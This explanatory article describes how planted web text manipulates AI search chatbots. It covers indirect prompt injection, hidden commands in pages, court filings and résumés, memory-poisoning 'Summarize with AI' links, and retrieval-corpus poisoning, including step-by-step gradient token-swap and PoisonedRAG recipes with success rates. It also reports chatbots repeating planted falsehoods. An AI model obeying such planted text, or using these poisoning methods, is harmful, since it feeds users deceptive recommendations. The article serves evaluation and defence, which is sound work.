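# Adversarial text that changes which sources an AI chatbot uses and what it answers, without users noticing

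## How a chatbot finds sources and writes an answer

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer. These *AI search systems* fetch pages written by third parties, and a language model turns extracts from those pages into a few paragraphs or a list of recommendations, usually with links. Some of the third parties gain if the system picks their page or names their product. *Planted text* is text that a third party publishes to influence such a system. In *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024) gave an early demonstration with a catalogue of fictitious coffee machines. After they added a line of gibberish to the entry for a $199 machine, the model began to list that machine first for a shopper who had asked for something affordable.

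### From question to answer

When a real shopper types that question, the system first determines whether to search the web. According to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information. If it doesn't search, the model answers from what it learned in training, and a page published last week has no influence on the answer.

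How often systems skip the search depends heavily on the question. In *Don't Measure Once*, Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026) sent 32 Swiss-German prompts to four engines up to ten times each. Only 42.2% of ChatGPT's runs carried a citation, which they attribute to its tendency to skip search on questions of definition. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) asked a mix of questions about product comparisons, technical details, news and opinion. ChatGPT searched on 98.3% of them, and none of the ten platforms tested fell below 80%. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (Tannenbaum, 2026), a paper from a company that sells AI-visibility services, reports on a small sample of real ChatGPT prompts, in which search queries followed 18 of 23 commercial prompts but only 2 of 55 informational ones. Shopping questions, where a seller has the most to gain, are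 therefore also among the most likely to trigger a web search.

Next the system rewrites the question as one or more search queries. In OpenAI's example, a researcher asks about the latest cancer drugs that target a protein called CCR8. ChatGPT turns this into a short keyword query, looks over the results and may then send a narrower query about one drug. It can also use saved memories, so if it remembers that a user is vegan, it may search for vegan restaurants when the user asks for restaurants nearby. Google, in its guide for website owners, calls its version *query fan-out*. For example, it turns a question about a lawn full of weeds into several simultaneous searches on herbicides, removal without chemicals and prevention. The author of a page therefore can't know exactly which queries the system will send, but the page has several chances to match one.

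Products differ in how much control the model has over the search. OpenAI's developer documentation describes a quick mode, in which the model passes the user's query to a search tool and works from the top results. It also describes a slower mode, in which a reasoning model manages the search itself. A system that issues several searches of its own before answering is a *search agent*. "Deep research" products are search agents.

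The *retriever* selects candidate pages for each query. Google's AI features use its ordinary search index and ranking systems, and consider only pages that could also appear in normal results with a snippet. ChatGPT sometimes sends its queries to outside search providers, and site owners who want their sites to appear must allow OpenAI's crawler to access them.

Some retrievers count the words that the query and page share, giving extra weight to rare words. Others compare *embeddings*, which are long lists of numbers that represent text. Language models process text as *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and an embedding can represent one token or, in a retriever, a whole passage. Training gives texts with similar meanings similar embeddings. The retriever converts the query into an embedding and fetches the passages whose embeddings are closest to it.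 Because closeness is calculated from the numbers alone, a passage can in principle score well without making sense to a person.

A *ranker*, often a language model itself, then puts the candidates in order. According to Liu and colleagues, it scores pages for relevance and credibility. In *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a critical survey of 45 studies, Martinez (2026) found that relevance to the topic and position among the extracts were the most reproducible influences on whether a model uses a source.

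The system then combines extracts from the top pages with the operator's instructions and the user's question. The combined text is the *context*, which is all the text the model is given when it writes its answer. The context has a size limit, and *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts* (2026) argues that, for this reason, a set of pages that would satisfy a human searcher is not yet a good input for a model. The material still has to be selected and arranged. *Exposure* occurs when the system has retrieved planted text and included it in the context.

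Finally, the model writes its answer one token at a time, and the system attaches citations. These are a poor record of what the model read. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in logs from March and April 2025, Perplexity's Sonar models visited about ten relevant pages per query and cited three or four, while Google's Gemini models gave no clickable citation in 92% of answers. The models are old by now, but any test that looks only at links could miss a planted page that contributed to an answer without being cited. The same problem may affect the 42.2% figure above, because Martinez treats the other 57.8% of ChatGPT runs as runs without a search, and some of them may have included a search but no citation.

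A citation also doesn't guarantee a recommendation. *Ask Again* (2026) compared repeated answers to the same request and found that they listed different items even when they had the same sources and the same search query.

### Why the model cannot separate reading from obeying

When the model starts writing, the operator's instructions and a stranger's web page are in the same context, and nothing in the design reliably distinguishes them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, David C writes, "There is only ever 'next token'." A language model only predicts what comes next, given all the text so far. A database engine, by contrast, treats commands and stored data differently, and a careful programmer can send the two separately so that a customer's name never runs as a command. In the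 post's example, a job applicant hides a line in a CV that instructs the screening model to approve it, and the model may obey even though the recruiter supplied the CV as data. This kind of attack is called *prompt injection*, and it is *indirect* when the attacker has no access to the system and only writes something that the system will later process.

Telephone networks once had the same problem. They carried control signals and voices on one channel, so a caller could operate the network by whistling, according to Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024). Engineers fixed this by redesigning the network to carry commands on a separate channel.

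Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turn the point into a theorem. Each token has a single embedding, so the word "should" enters the model as the same numbers whether the operator or a stranger typed it. Now imagine an ideal detector that looks at the model's internal numbers and guesses whether a piece of text came from a trusted or an untrusted source, with both equally likely. Its lowest possible error rate is

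error = ½ × (1 − TV)

The total variation distance (TV) measures how much the distributions of numbers from the two sources differ. If the distributions are identical, TV is 0 and the detector can do no better than chance. The error reaches zero only when TV is 1, meaning the distributions don't overlap.

For the raw embeddings, the overlap follows from the shared vocabulary. Deeper in the model, the numbers also reflect a token's position and surroundings, and there Pant and colleagues assume the overlap instead of deriving it. Their result rules out guaranteed perfect protection, but still allows for defences that work most of the time. It does not cover designs that process trusted and untrusted text in separate pipelines, or that leave permissions to an outside program. Developers commonly use weaker measures than these, such as putting markers around web text, labelling it or adding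 a warning. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) considers these measures useful but says they create no hard boundary.

Even a perfect boundary between data and instructions would not solve much of the problem in AI search. The theorem covers decisions such as whether to refuse a request or use a tool, and under it the model can still respond to what a text means. A shopping recommendation should depend on what the product pages contain, so text that only makes a stronger case for a product does not violate the boundary.

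### The three kinds of planted text

An *optimised string* is planted text that an algorithm finds by swapping tokens to raise a score, and it often looks like nonsense. A *hidden instruction* is a command to the model, usually in a form that people viewing the page cannot see. *Persuasive rewriting* uses fluent text, without a command, to make the model more likely to favour a page.

The line on the coffee-machine page was an optimised string that Kumar and Lakkaraju found using a gradient. A model calculates its output from the embeddings. Anyone who has the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can work out how a tiny change to each number in the embeddings would raise or lower the chance of a particular answer. The *gradient* is the full set of these rates of change. It shows which small changes would help, but not which input would work best. Tokens can't be changed by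 tiny amounts, so the algorithm uses the gradient to shortlist promising replacements, makes a swap and starts again. An attacker without the weights needs another way to search.

*Generative engine optimisation* (GEO) means editing content so that AI search systems show, cite or recommend it more. Honest publishers do this too, for example when a shop adds accurate prices to its pages. Martinez would distinguish this from manipulation by asking whether the facts remain true and the evidence is genuine, whether the page hides commands to the model, and whether it discloses its commercial purpose. A retriever or ranker can check little of this from the text alone.

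### Who can publish a source

Google's guide confirms that its AI features can show what people write about products in blogs and forum discussions. It adds that Google's ranking systems favour high-quality content and that other systems block spam. Reporters have found such systems fairly easy to get past. Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026) describes a researcher who invented a deodorant brand and got ChatGPT to recommend it over real products. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the reporter Thomas Germain describes changing chatbots' answers by posting, on a personal website, one false article about technology journalists who excel at eating hot dogs.

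Liu and colleagues tested this systematically by inventing a concept that had no presence on the web and posting about it on sites that AI search platforms already cited often. Within seven days, 8 of the 10 platforms had cited the posts. Getting onto such sites took little effort. Of the 22 publishing sites they examined, 15 had low or medium barriers to opening an account and posting, and 18 let posts through within minutes or with no visible delay. They also paid a GEO vendor $14 for 13 posts on another invented topic. One platform cited a post within the hour, though a single purchase cannot show how often this works.

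The choice of site mattered more than the amount of text. Articles on a self-hosted WordPress site remained uncited after a week, even when there were 40 of them. Germain, however, succeeded with a personal site. Perhaps search engines had already indexed that site, but neither Germain nor Liu and colleagues tested this. Both chose topics with little or no competing material. Few genuine pages rank journalists by hot dogs eaten, and none could describe a concept that Liu and colleagues had just made up. Liu and colleagues do not claim reliable control over arbitrary answers.

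### How the stages combine

Martinez's survey gives a simple identity for putting the stages together. The chance that a system cites a source equals the chance that it searches, times the chance that it retrieves the source when it searches, times the chance that it cites the source once it has retrieved it:

Pr(cited) = Pr(search) × Pr(retrieved | search) × Pr(cited | retrieved, search)

The vertical bar means "given". The table gives a worked example with invented numbers, in which planted text makes a retrieved page four times as likely to be cited.

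| Invented case | Search | Retrieved, given search | Cited, given retrieval | Cited overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded topic, honest page | 80% | 5% | 20% | 0.8% |
| Crowded topic, planted text | 80% | 5% | 80% | 3.2% |
| Crowded topic, planted text that also hurts retrieval | 80% | 1% | 80% | 0.64% |
| Obscure topic, honest page | 80% | 90% | 20% | 14.4% |
| Obscure topic, planted text | 80% | 90% | 80% | 57.6% |

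An experiment that gives the page directly to the model would show a jump from 20% to 80% in all of these cases. But users would see the page in about 3% of answers on the crowded topic and in more than half of answers on the obscure one.

Much of the research gives the chatbot the page directly. Kumar and Lakkaraju put the coffee machines into the context, which in effect sets the first two factors to 1, and Martinez finds that most of the evidence on GEO also starts from a page the system already has. A rewrite can also backfire. Martinez reports that in SAGEO Arena, a test bed with 171,003 documents that includes retrieval and ranking, optimising only the body text of pages made them about 9% less likely to reach the top 20 and cut final citations by 6%.

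The identity counts citations, but a seller cares more about being named. Tannenbaum adds the ways a brand can enter an answer without any visible source, such as the model knowing it from training. On four of 16 parenting-related prompts in that paper, ChatGPT cited nothing in any of ten runs, yet established brands could still appear. When the system did search, repeated runs of the same prompt named the brand more often if its own site was among the sources, by 40.2 percentage points on GPT and 49.0 on Gemini. These are observations from a vendor's clients, and whatever led the engine to the site in a given run may also have led it to name the brand.

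## Deciding which attacker to test against

An AI search system can resist one attacker and fail against another, so an evaluator has to decide which attacker to imitate before running a test. A researcher who has the model's weights can compute a string that raises a product's ranking, while a shop owner can only rewrite a product page and wait for any effect. The choice depends mostly on what access the attacker has to the system, whether they know its instructions, what text they can write, and what they want from the answer.

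### Access, knowledge, text and goal

A *white-box* attacker has the model's weights and can calculate gradients, as Kumar and Lakkaraju did for their coffee machine. A *black-box* attacker can only send queries and read the answers, and a *no-access* attacker can do neither. Anyone can query a public chatbot, so a shop has black-box access to it, but the answers reveal little. Martinez points out that publishers generally can't see the full set of retrieved pages, the ranker's scores or the model's internal states. Someone writing for an organisation's internal system, such as a tool that screens job applications, usually has no access. White-box access is rare outside laboratories but possible, because some operators build on models whose weights anyone can download. An attacker who learns which model an operator uses can then work with an exact copy.

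The *system prompt* is the operator's standing instructions to the model. Knowing it matters most when an attacker optimises a string, because the gradient depends on everything in the context, including those instructions, the shopper's question and the competing products. An attacker who guesses wrongly optimises the string for a context that won't occur. Writing a command requires less knowledge. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, collected 15,387 commands to AI models from web pages and server responses. Of these, 99% were instructions to drop the current task, whatever it was, and only nine were attempts to extract a system prompt.

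What an attacker can write depends on where they can write it. The owner of a page controls all of it, including parts that visitors never see, such as comments in the code, metadata and the headers the server sends with the page. The owner also writes the title and description that a search engine may use for the *snippet*, the short extract under a link. A commenter gets only a few lines, but the page may rank far better than anything the commenter owns. Researchers have used planted Reddit comments to attack complete search agents. A marketplace seller writes a whole listing on someone else's site. An attacker can also write the user's own message, through a link or button that opens an assistant with a prompt filled in.

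About half of the commands that Khodayari and colleagues found were in server headers, and a system that extracts only a page's text never passes those to the model. So an evaluator who tests hidden text needs to know what the system extracts.

An attacker may aim to be retrieved, cited, ranked first or endorsed, and achieving one of these goals doesn't guarantee the next. Many companies publish a list of the best products in their field and put themselves at the top. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* that the search consultant Lily Ray tracked such lists across 100 searches for business software. In 83% of the Google AI answers that cited a company's own list, the recommendation left that company out. Ray sells advice to sites that Google has penalised, so the finding suits Ray's business, but it shows why counting citations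 can badly overstate an attacker's success. For an attacker who wants to discredit a rival or spread a false claim, the wording of the answer matters more than the link.

The table combines the four questions into six attack models.

| Attack model | Access | Knowledge of system prompt | Text the attacker writes | Usual goal | Realistic for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and wait | None needed | None | Own page, with its title and snippet | Be retrieved, cited or endorsed | Shop, marketing firm, scammer, propagandist |
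| Publish, query and revise | Black-box | Guesses from the answers | Own pages, paid articles, press releases | Rank first, be endorsed | Marketing firm, well-funded propagandist, determined shop |
| Write on other people's sites | None or black-box | None | Comments, forum posts, listings | Be endorsed, discredit a rival, spread a false claim | Marketing firm, scammer, propagandist |
| Hide commands in a page | None or black-box | None | Invisible text, code comments, metadata, headers | Be cited, rank first, be endorsed | Scammer, or a shop or firm that accepts the risk of a penalty |
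| Pre-fill the user's prompt | Black-box | None | Link or button that opens an assistant | Be endorsed in later conversations | Shop, marketing firm, scammer |
| Optimise a string | White-box, or a similar model as a stand-in | Full, or a good guess | Product entry or page | Be retrieved, rank first | Mostly researchers |

A shop can edit its own pages, ask a public chatbot the questions its customers ask, and install a ready-made button, but it also has a reputation to lose. A marketing firm works for many clients, so it can afford to query several systems every day, compare wordings, and buy space on other sites. In Search Engine Journal's *Prediction*, Ray writes that several companies openly sell paid mentions and places in "best of" lists to influence AI answers, usually without disclosure.

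A scammer can use the same methods, but needs them to work only until the victim pays, and can abandon a domain once a search engine blocks it. A propagandist may be patient enough to spread one claim across many sites, but a political claim often has to compete with many other pages. None of these four is likely to have a commercial chatbot's weights or to know which competing pages will be in its context.

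Published experiments often assume more than that. Martinez notes that Pfrommer and colleagues supplied the page addresses themselves when they raised a target by about three places on a Perplexity model, so their text did not have to get past retrieval. In CORE, an attack on rankers, the target always starts last in a fixed list of ten products, and the method can produce fabricated reviews. Such results apply to an attacker whose text has already reached the model.

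### Which attackers exist

Thomas Germain's hot-dog article of February 2026 is a clear example of an attack that consists only of publishing text and waiting. Germain told Scientific American that Google and ChatGPT were repeating his invented ranking within 24 hours. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, Gemini copied the text almost word for word, but Anthropic's Claude did not use it. By the time Gizmodo checked, Google's summary no longer named any journalist, and ChatGPT, when pressed, dismissed the claim as coming from a single misleading or humorous source.

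Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to copy the trick by publishing a rival article that ranked her first, but the chatbot kept naming Germain. Germain attributes this to several other pages that had repeated the original claim by then, including the BBC's own report that it was false. A single test on one system could have produced any of these results, depending on when it was run.

Companies use the same approach to make money. Gizmodo lists examples that Germain found. AI answers repeated a cannabis brand's false claim that its gummies have no side effects, and answers about hair-transplant clinics and gold retirement accounts drew on press releases from the companies they favoured. *How Companies Hijack AI Chatbots* (Phan Nay, 2026) describes an author who paid about US$80 to issue a press release that called the author's own new book "bestselling". Hundreds of sites carried it,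 including the Associated Press, and Google's AI summary then recommended the book to a consultant who searched for bestsellers on the subject. This was one consultant's demonstration, but it suggests that an attacker can get onto well-known sites very cheaply.

Microsoft (2026) found companies that tried to change what AI assistants remember, a practice it calls "AI recommendation poisoning". Its security researchers examined links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and identified 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and legal services. A visitor who clicks a website's "Summarize with AI" button opens an assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asks for a summary of the page and also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant stores this, it may favour the company weeks later. ChatGPT can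 draw on saved memories when it writes search queries, so a planted memory might also change which pages it finds.

A model that perfectly separated web text from user text could still obey the command, because it arrives as the user's own message. All 31 companies were real businesses, including one security vendor. Anyone can get free software that makes such buttons. But Microsoft counted attempts and does not report how many changed a recommendation. The effect varied between assistants and over time. Microsoft, which sells security products, could no longer reproduce some earlier behaviours in its own assistant, Copilot.

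Commands on ordinary web pages are rare. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion pages from an October 2025 web crawl for 3,963 phrases typical of such commands, then reviewed the matches to exclude tutorials and news reports. They confirmed 12,075 commands on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. Searches of two other databases brought the total to 15,387.

Only about a tenth of these commands concerned reputation. About 1,040 were meant to promote a product or other content, 502 to get a positive review, and 542, from just two sites, to get a citation. (A command can fall into several categories.) None of the categories covers attacks on a rival. Far more of the commands were meant to make AI crawlers produce garbage, to identify bots or to stop them from reusing a site's text, so most people who write to AI models on the web seem to be defending their sites against them.

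Site owners had placed 81% of the commands in the crawl, and commenters less than 2%. But on 81 of the 285 affected sites, the command was in a comment or similar post. This share is larger because one owner can put the same line on thousands of pages, which counts as only one site. The commands also tend to stay up, since 66% of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier already contained one then.

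Khodayari and colleagues tested the commands by asking 13 models to summarise pages that contained them. The commercial models followed the command in 5 of 800 runs. Small open models did so in 8% of runs when they received the page as plain text. Many of these commands were crude and did not refer to the model's task, and a more careful attacker can do much better. According to Search Engine Journal, Torrielli and colleagues at the University of Turin wrote hidden instructions specifically for the review of scientific papers, and these steered ChatGPT and Gemini towards a positive review in more than 98% of runs. An evaluator who copies commands from the web will learn how a system handles typical commands, but little about how it handles a competent attacker.

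People also plant text in documents they submit. The same account reports a study by Zhang and colleagues of 196,682 résumés, about 1% of which contained hidden text meant for screening software. Over 90% of these hid only blocks of keywords, as website owners did 25 years ago, and no commands. Up to one résumé in a thousand therefore contained a command, a far higher rate than on the web, though the two studies used different methods. Perhaps applicants are more confident that a machine will read what they write.

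Courts have been targeted too. In July 2026, a man suing a weight-loss surgery group in Connecticut filed a motion with tiny white text that told any AI model to agree with it. Ifrah Law describes this as apparently the first confirmed attack of its kind on an American court. It failed because the court does not use AI to process documents, and someone there noticed the extra white space. When 404 Media uploaded the motion to ChatGPT for *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, the chatbot rejected the motion and, when asked, answered that it had detected the hidden text and ignored it. The judge now requires the man to file on paper. In a Brazilian case described in Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* (2026), the court did have AI tools, and it fined two lawyers for hiding white-on-white instructions to those tools.

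An experiment that puts adversarial text directly into the model's context is realistic for systems that process résumés or court filings, because those documents reach the model without passing through a retriever. For web search, the same experiment leaves out retrieval, which might have stopped the attack.

None of these reports contains a confirmed case of an optimised string being used outside a laboratory. That is weak evidence that nobody uses them. Khodayari and colleagues searched for known phrases, so they would have missed both strings of nonsense and persuasive rewriting. They considered a filter based on *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, which is high for nonsense. They rejected it because it would have taken too much computation to run on more than a billion pages.

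There is also little evidence on scammers and propagandists. All of Microsoft's cases involved real companies. Phan Nay quotes the disinformation researcher Ahmed Al-Rawi, who warns that others could use the same methods to spread harmful claims about vulnerable groups, but gives no example of anyone doing so with a chatbot. Still, the methods take few resources and the motives are obvious, so an evaluator should include these attackers, especially for questions about health or money.

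A sensible first test for a public AI search system imitates an attacker who publishes fluent text on their own page or buys space on another site, and who has no access to the system beyond querying it. The next tests cover commands in pages and comments, as well as the *preference manipulation attacks* that researchers have tried on commercial systems, where text on a page pushes the model to favour that page's product. Pre-filled links matter only if the system accepts them, and they do lasting damage only if it also keeps memories. Optimised strings are worth testing thoroughly when an attacker could download the model, and otherwise serve as a worst case.

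### Where optimisation becomes manipulation

Like most honest publishers, the most likely attacker is a business that writes about itself. Many marketers regard GEO as ordinary marketing for a new kind of reader, and much of it is. A guide in Search Engine Journal argues that buyers of business software want to know how a product handles their data, how long it takes to install and whom it doesn't suit. An assistant can pass this on more reliably if the company has written it down. Google's own advice on appearing in its AI answers is mostly to write useful pages that its crawler can read. The consultant Edward Sturm told Phan Nay that most marketers only want to put products in front of customers, and that fear of lawsuits and search-engine blacklists has kept them from spreading lies.

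This defence is weaker when readers can't easily see whose opinion they are reading. The Search Engine Journal guide repeats Nicholas Thompson's observation that Shopify publishes dozens of lists of the best e-commerce platforms, all ranking Shopify first, and that ChatGPT recommends Shopify and cites those lists. Visitors to Shopify's blog can discount its opinion of Shopify, but in a chatbot's answer the same opinion looks like independent advice unless the user checks the links.

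An edit has to pass all four tests set by Martinez's questions about facts, evidence, hidden commands and disclosure. It must keep the qualifications as well as the facts, and not invent faults in competitors.

Suppose a shop wants a chatbot to recommend its coffee machine. It could move the price and warranty terms to the top of the product page and add the brewing time from a laboratory report, with a link. Or it could set up a review site under a different name and publish a comparison of ten machines that nobody has tested, ranking its own first and inventing breakdowns for its main rival.

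| Martinez's test | Clearer product page | Fake comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning preserved | Passes: the facts are the same and easier to find | Fails: it describes tests that never took place |
| Evidence authentic | Passes: anyone can open the laboratory report | Fails: there are no results to check |
| No hidden commands | Passes | Passes: the text is ordinary prose |
| Interest disclosed, rivals treated fairly | Passes: it is plainly the shop's own page | Fails: it conceals the owner and smears a rival |

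The fake comparison fails three of the tests, but a filter that looks for nonsense or commands would let it through because it contains neither.

Real cases can be harder to classify. The marketing agency Nectiv added a page of "AI Instructions & Information" to its website, linked from the footer, which said the agency works with brands above $30 million in annual recurring revenue. That detail appeared nowhere else on the site, and within 48 hours ChatGPT was repeating it and citing the page. The page is public and the claim may well be true, but the page is written for machines. It would probably count as "shaping" in the Search Engine Journal guide, which uses the term for visible but slanted text and places it between honest evidence and poisoning. Under Martinez's tests, the classification depends on whether the page informs or instructs.

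A fair test needs honest edits as well as dishonest ones. If a system moves a page up because the page now states its facts more clearly, the system is working as intended. An evaluator who counts that as a successful attack would push the operator towards penalising anyone who describes their own products well. Martinez warns that overly strict filters against promotion can penalise small publishers in this way.

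### What Google forbids

Google's spam policy for web search now explicitly includes "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" in its definition of spam. PPC Land (2026) reports that Google published this clarification on 15 May 2026 and describes it as applying existing rules, not adding a new one.

Those rules cover several of the methods above. They forbid text that a site hides from visitors to manipulate search engines, such as white text on a white background or text with a font size of zero. They also forbid spam in comments and forum posts, pages produced in bulk to manipulate rankings, and sites that pose as a company's official customer support. A business may pay for links only if they carry a label that stops them from passing on ranking credit. Google looks for violations with automated systems and, where needed, human reviewers. Offending sites may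 rank lower or disappear from the results.

Ray calls self-ranking lists a "gray area" in Search Engine Journal's *Is Google Finally Cracking Down On Self-Promotional Listicles?*, since they can mislead users without plainly breaking a rule. Google has been discouraging them anyway. *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam* (Schwartz, 2026) reports a warning from Mueller, Google's search advocate, that its systems would eventually catch such tactics. *Google Told CMOs To Stop 'Top 10' Listicles. Here's Its Example* (Southern, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Google's marketing account told chief marketing officers to stop publishing "top 10" lists. Google also released four spam updates between March and September 2026, compared with one in all of 2025.

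The policy applies only to Google Search, so it doesn't obviously cover a button that plants a memory in ChatGPT or a page that other search providers index. Even within Google Search, enforcement at the source is difficult, as Southern notes in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (2026), citing a Cornell Tech paper. An established shop that depends on search traffic has good reason to avoid a penalty, so an evaluator can expect some restraint from it, but none from a scammer with a disposable domain.

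## Testing whether planted text can get itself retrieved

After an attacker's page passes the spam filters, the retriever still has to select it, and may pick only ten passages out of several million. Most research on this step uses a closed collection of documents. The researchers add a few passages of their own to the collection, which is called *corpus poisoning*, and count how often the retriever returns at least one of them.

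### How one passage can serve a whole topic

An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers. The simplest retrievers score a passage by taking the *dot product* of its vector and the query's, which means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the results. The retriever returns the passages with the highest scores.

An attacker rarely knows how a shopper will phrase a question, so the planted passage has to score well on many queries at once. Call the query vectors q₁ to qₙ and the passage vector p. The average score is

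(q₁·p + q₂·p + … + qₙ·p) / n = ((q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ) / n) · p = q̄ · p

Every term contains p, so p factors out. Any number of queries can therefore be replaced by their average vector, q̄, and the passage with the best average score is the one with the highest dot product with q̄.

The table works this through with invented vectors of two numbers each. Real embeddings have hundreds, but the arithmetic is the same.

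| Passage | Query: quiet coffee machine (0.8, 0.6) | Query: cheap coffee machine (0.6, 0.8) | Average of the two coffee queries (0.7, 0.7) | Query: weeds in a lawn (−0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest page on quiet machines (0.96, 0.28) | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.87 | −0.35 |
| Honest page on cheap machines (0.28, 0.96) | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Honest page on lawns (−0.8, 0.6) | −0.28 | 0.00 | −0.14 | 0.96 |
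| Planted passage (0.71, 0.71) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.14 |

The planted passage points in the same direction as the average coffee query, and it scores higher than the specialised page on both coffee questions. The attacker did not need to see the honest pages to construct it. A page that matched the first query exactly would score 1.00 and outrank it, but the system retrieves several passages, so second place is usually enough.

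All the vectors in the table have a length of about 1. If the retriever uses raw dot products, a longer vector scores proportionally higher. A planted passage at (7.1, 7.1) would score 1.42 on the lawn query and beat the lawn page, even though it has nothing to do with lawns. Other retrievers use *cosine similarity*, which divides the dot product by both lengths to compare only the vectors' directions. This removes the advantage of length, but an attacker can still write a passage whose vector points in roughly the same direction as the average query.

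When the queries are too varied for one average to represent them, the attacker can cluster similar queries and write one passage for each cluster.

### From a vector to words

The attacker can calculate the ideal vector but has to publish text, and no simple formula turns one into the other. The usual solution comes from *HotFlip* (2017), a method for fooling text classifiers by changing single characters. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, adapted it to retrieval. It needs the retriever's weights and works like this:

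1. Start with any passage and pick one token in it.
2. Calculate g, the gradient of the score for that token's embedding.
3. For every other token in the vocabulary, estimate the gain from a swap as (e_new − e_old) · g, where e_new and e_old are the embeddings of the new and old tokens.
4. Try the most promising swaps, calculate the true score for each, and keep the best one if it is an improvement.
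5. Pick another token and repeat. Zhong and colleagues did this 5,000 times per passage.

The estimate in step 3 takes little compute because one multiplication covers the whole vocabulary. But a swap is too large a change for the estimate to be exact, so the attacker has to check the true score in step 4.

This procedure doesn't favor grammatical text. Retrievers are trained on real queries and passages, so their training does little to determine where they place nonsense. A jumble of words associated with a topic can land very close to the average query, perhaps closer than a proper sentence, because a sentence is always about something in particular. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2024) gives an example aimed at questions about Harry Potter that strings together film vocabulary, a reference to wizards and an actor's surname with no syntax.

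An attacker publishes text, but the algorithm that optimises it works on tokens, and the same text can split into tokens in more than one way. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that passages from the older method often turned into different tokens when converted to text and back, and lost much of their effect. An evaluator who feeds optimised tokens straight into the model will therefore overstate what an attacker can do by publishing a page. Ben-Tov and Sharif's own algorithm, GASLITE, discards any candidate whose tokens change in this conversion. It also swaps several tokens per round and averages the gradient over many slight variations of the passage. Removing any one of these three features lowered its success by 5 to 16%.

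### Attacks by someone who has the weights

Zhong and colleagues tested five retrievers on a collection of 2.6 million passages. A single planted passage of 50 tokens reached the top 20 for 84.2% of queries that the attacker had not seen on Contriever, a retriever popular in research. One passage reached the top 20 for at most 1% of queries on the other four. Fifty passages raised this to between 18.8% and 80.9%. With 500 passages, all five retrievers returned planted text for at least half of the queries.

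The passages also worked in collections they had not been written for. Fifty passages optimised on general questions reached the top 20 for 94.1% of questions in a financial collection, again on Contriever. They did not carry over to other retrievers. Success was below 0.5% even between Contriever and a further-trained version of it, and zero against *BM25*, the standard keyword method. BM25 gives the most weight to rare words, and a short passage can't contain the rare words from thousands of different queries.

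Ben-Tov and Sharif compared nine retrievers by planting passages in a collection of 8.8 million. Each planted passage consisted of a fixed message followed by 100 optimised tokens, and they varied how much the attacker knew about the queries. They found Contriever unusually easy to attack, so studies that rely on it probably exaggerate the danger to other systems.

| What the attacker knows | Passages planted | Result for GASLITE |
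|---|---|---|
| The exact query | 1 | First place for all 50 queries on all nine retrievers |
| The topic, with a sample of queries | 10 | Top ten for more than half of unseen queries on six of nine retrievers |
| Only a sample of queries on every subject | 100 | Top ten for 5–20% of unseen queries on most retrievers |

The middle row is closest to a seller's position. Ben-Tov and Sharif invented a phone brand and generated 150 questions that a phone buyer might ask. They used half the questions to optimise the passages and the other half to test them. Ten copies of a plain advertisement never reached the top ten, but ten optimised passages did so for 76.2% of the unseen questions. Before the attack, text about the iPhone had appeared for 77.5% of them, helped by about 115,000 passages that mentioned it. The advertisement absurdly promised that the phone would delete its owner's most important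 photos, but a retriever has no way to penalise a passage for absurdity.

Retrievers that use raw dot products were generally easier to attack, as expected from the arithmetic above. Retrievers that use cosine similarity tended to be easier to attack when their embeddings bunch together, so that even two random texts look fairly similar. One passage can then be close to more queries. This is a correlation across a handful of models, and Ben-Tov and Sharif leave its cause to later work.

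All of this requires the retriever's weights, which an attacker can realistically get when an organisation builds its chatbot on a free retriever. One of the nine, MiniLM, had more than 300 million downloads by February 2025. It is also the default in OpenWebUI, a chat program that can answer questions about a user's own documents. Ben-Tov and Sharif loaded the seven Harry Potter books into OpenWebUI, with ten passages they had already made hidden in the first book, and asked 20 questions about the main character. A planted passage reached the top three for 65% of the questions, and 35% of the answers turned negative about Harry. The same message without the optimised tokens reached the top three for 5% of the questions and changed no answers.

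### Two conditions for changing the answer

The gap between 65% and 35% arises because retrieval is only half of the attacker's task. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) splits the task into two conditions: the retriever must return the planted text for the target question, and the model must give the attacker's answer when it reads that text.

Each planted text begins with the target question, which gets it retrieved, followed by a short passage that a language model wrote to support a false answer. Retrievers look for text similar to the user's question, so repeating the question works without gradients or access to the retriever. With five such texts per question planted among 2,681,468 legitimate ones, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97 of 100 questions.

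Each part does much worse alone. The table shows results on the same collection, again with five texts per question.

| Planted text | Share of planted texts retrieved | Attacker's answer given |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| Nonsense from the method of Zhong and colleagues | 99% | 1% |
| The false passage alone | 48% | 69% |
| The question followed by the false passage | 96% | 97% |

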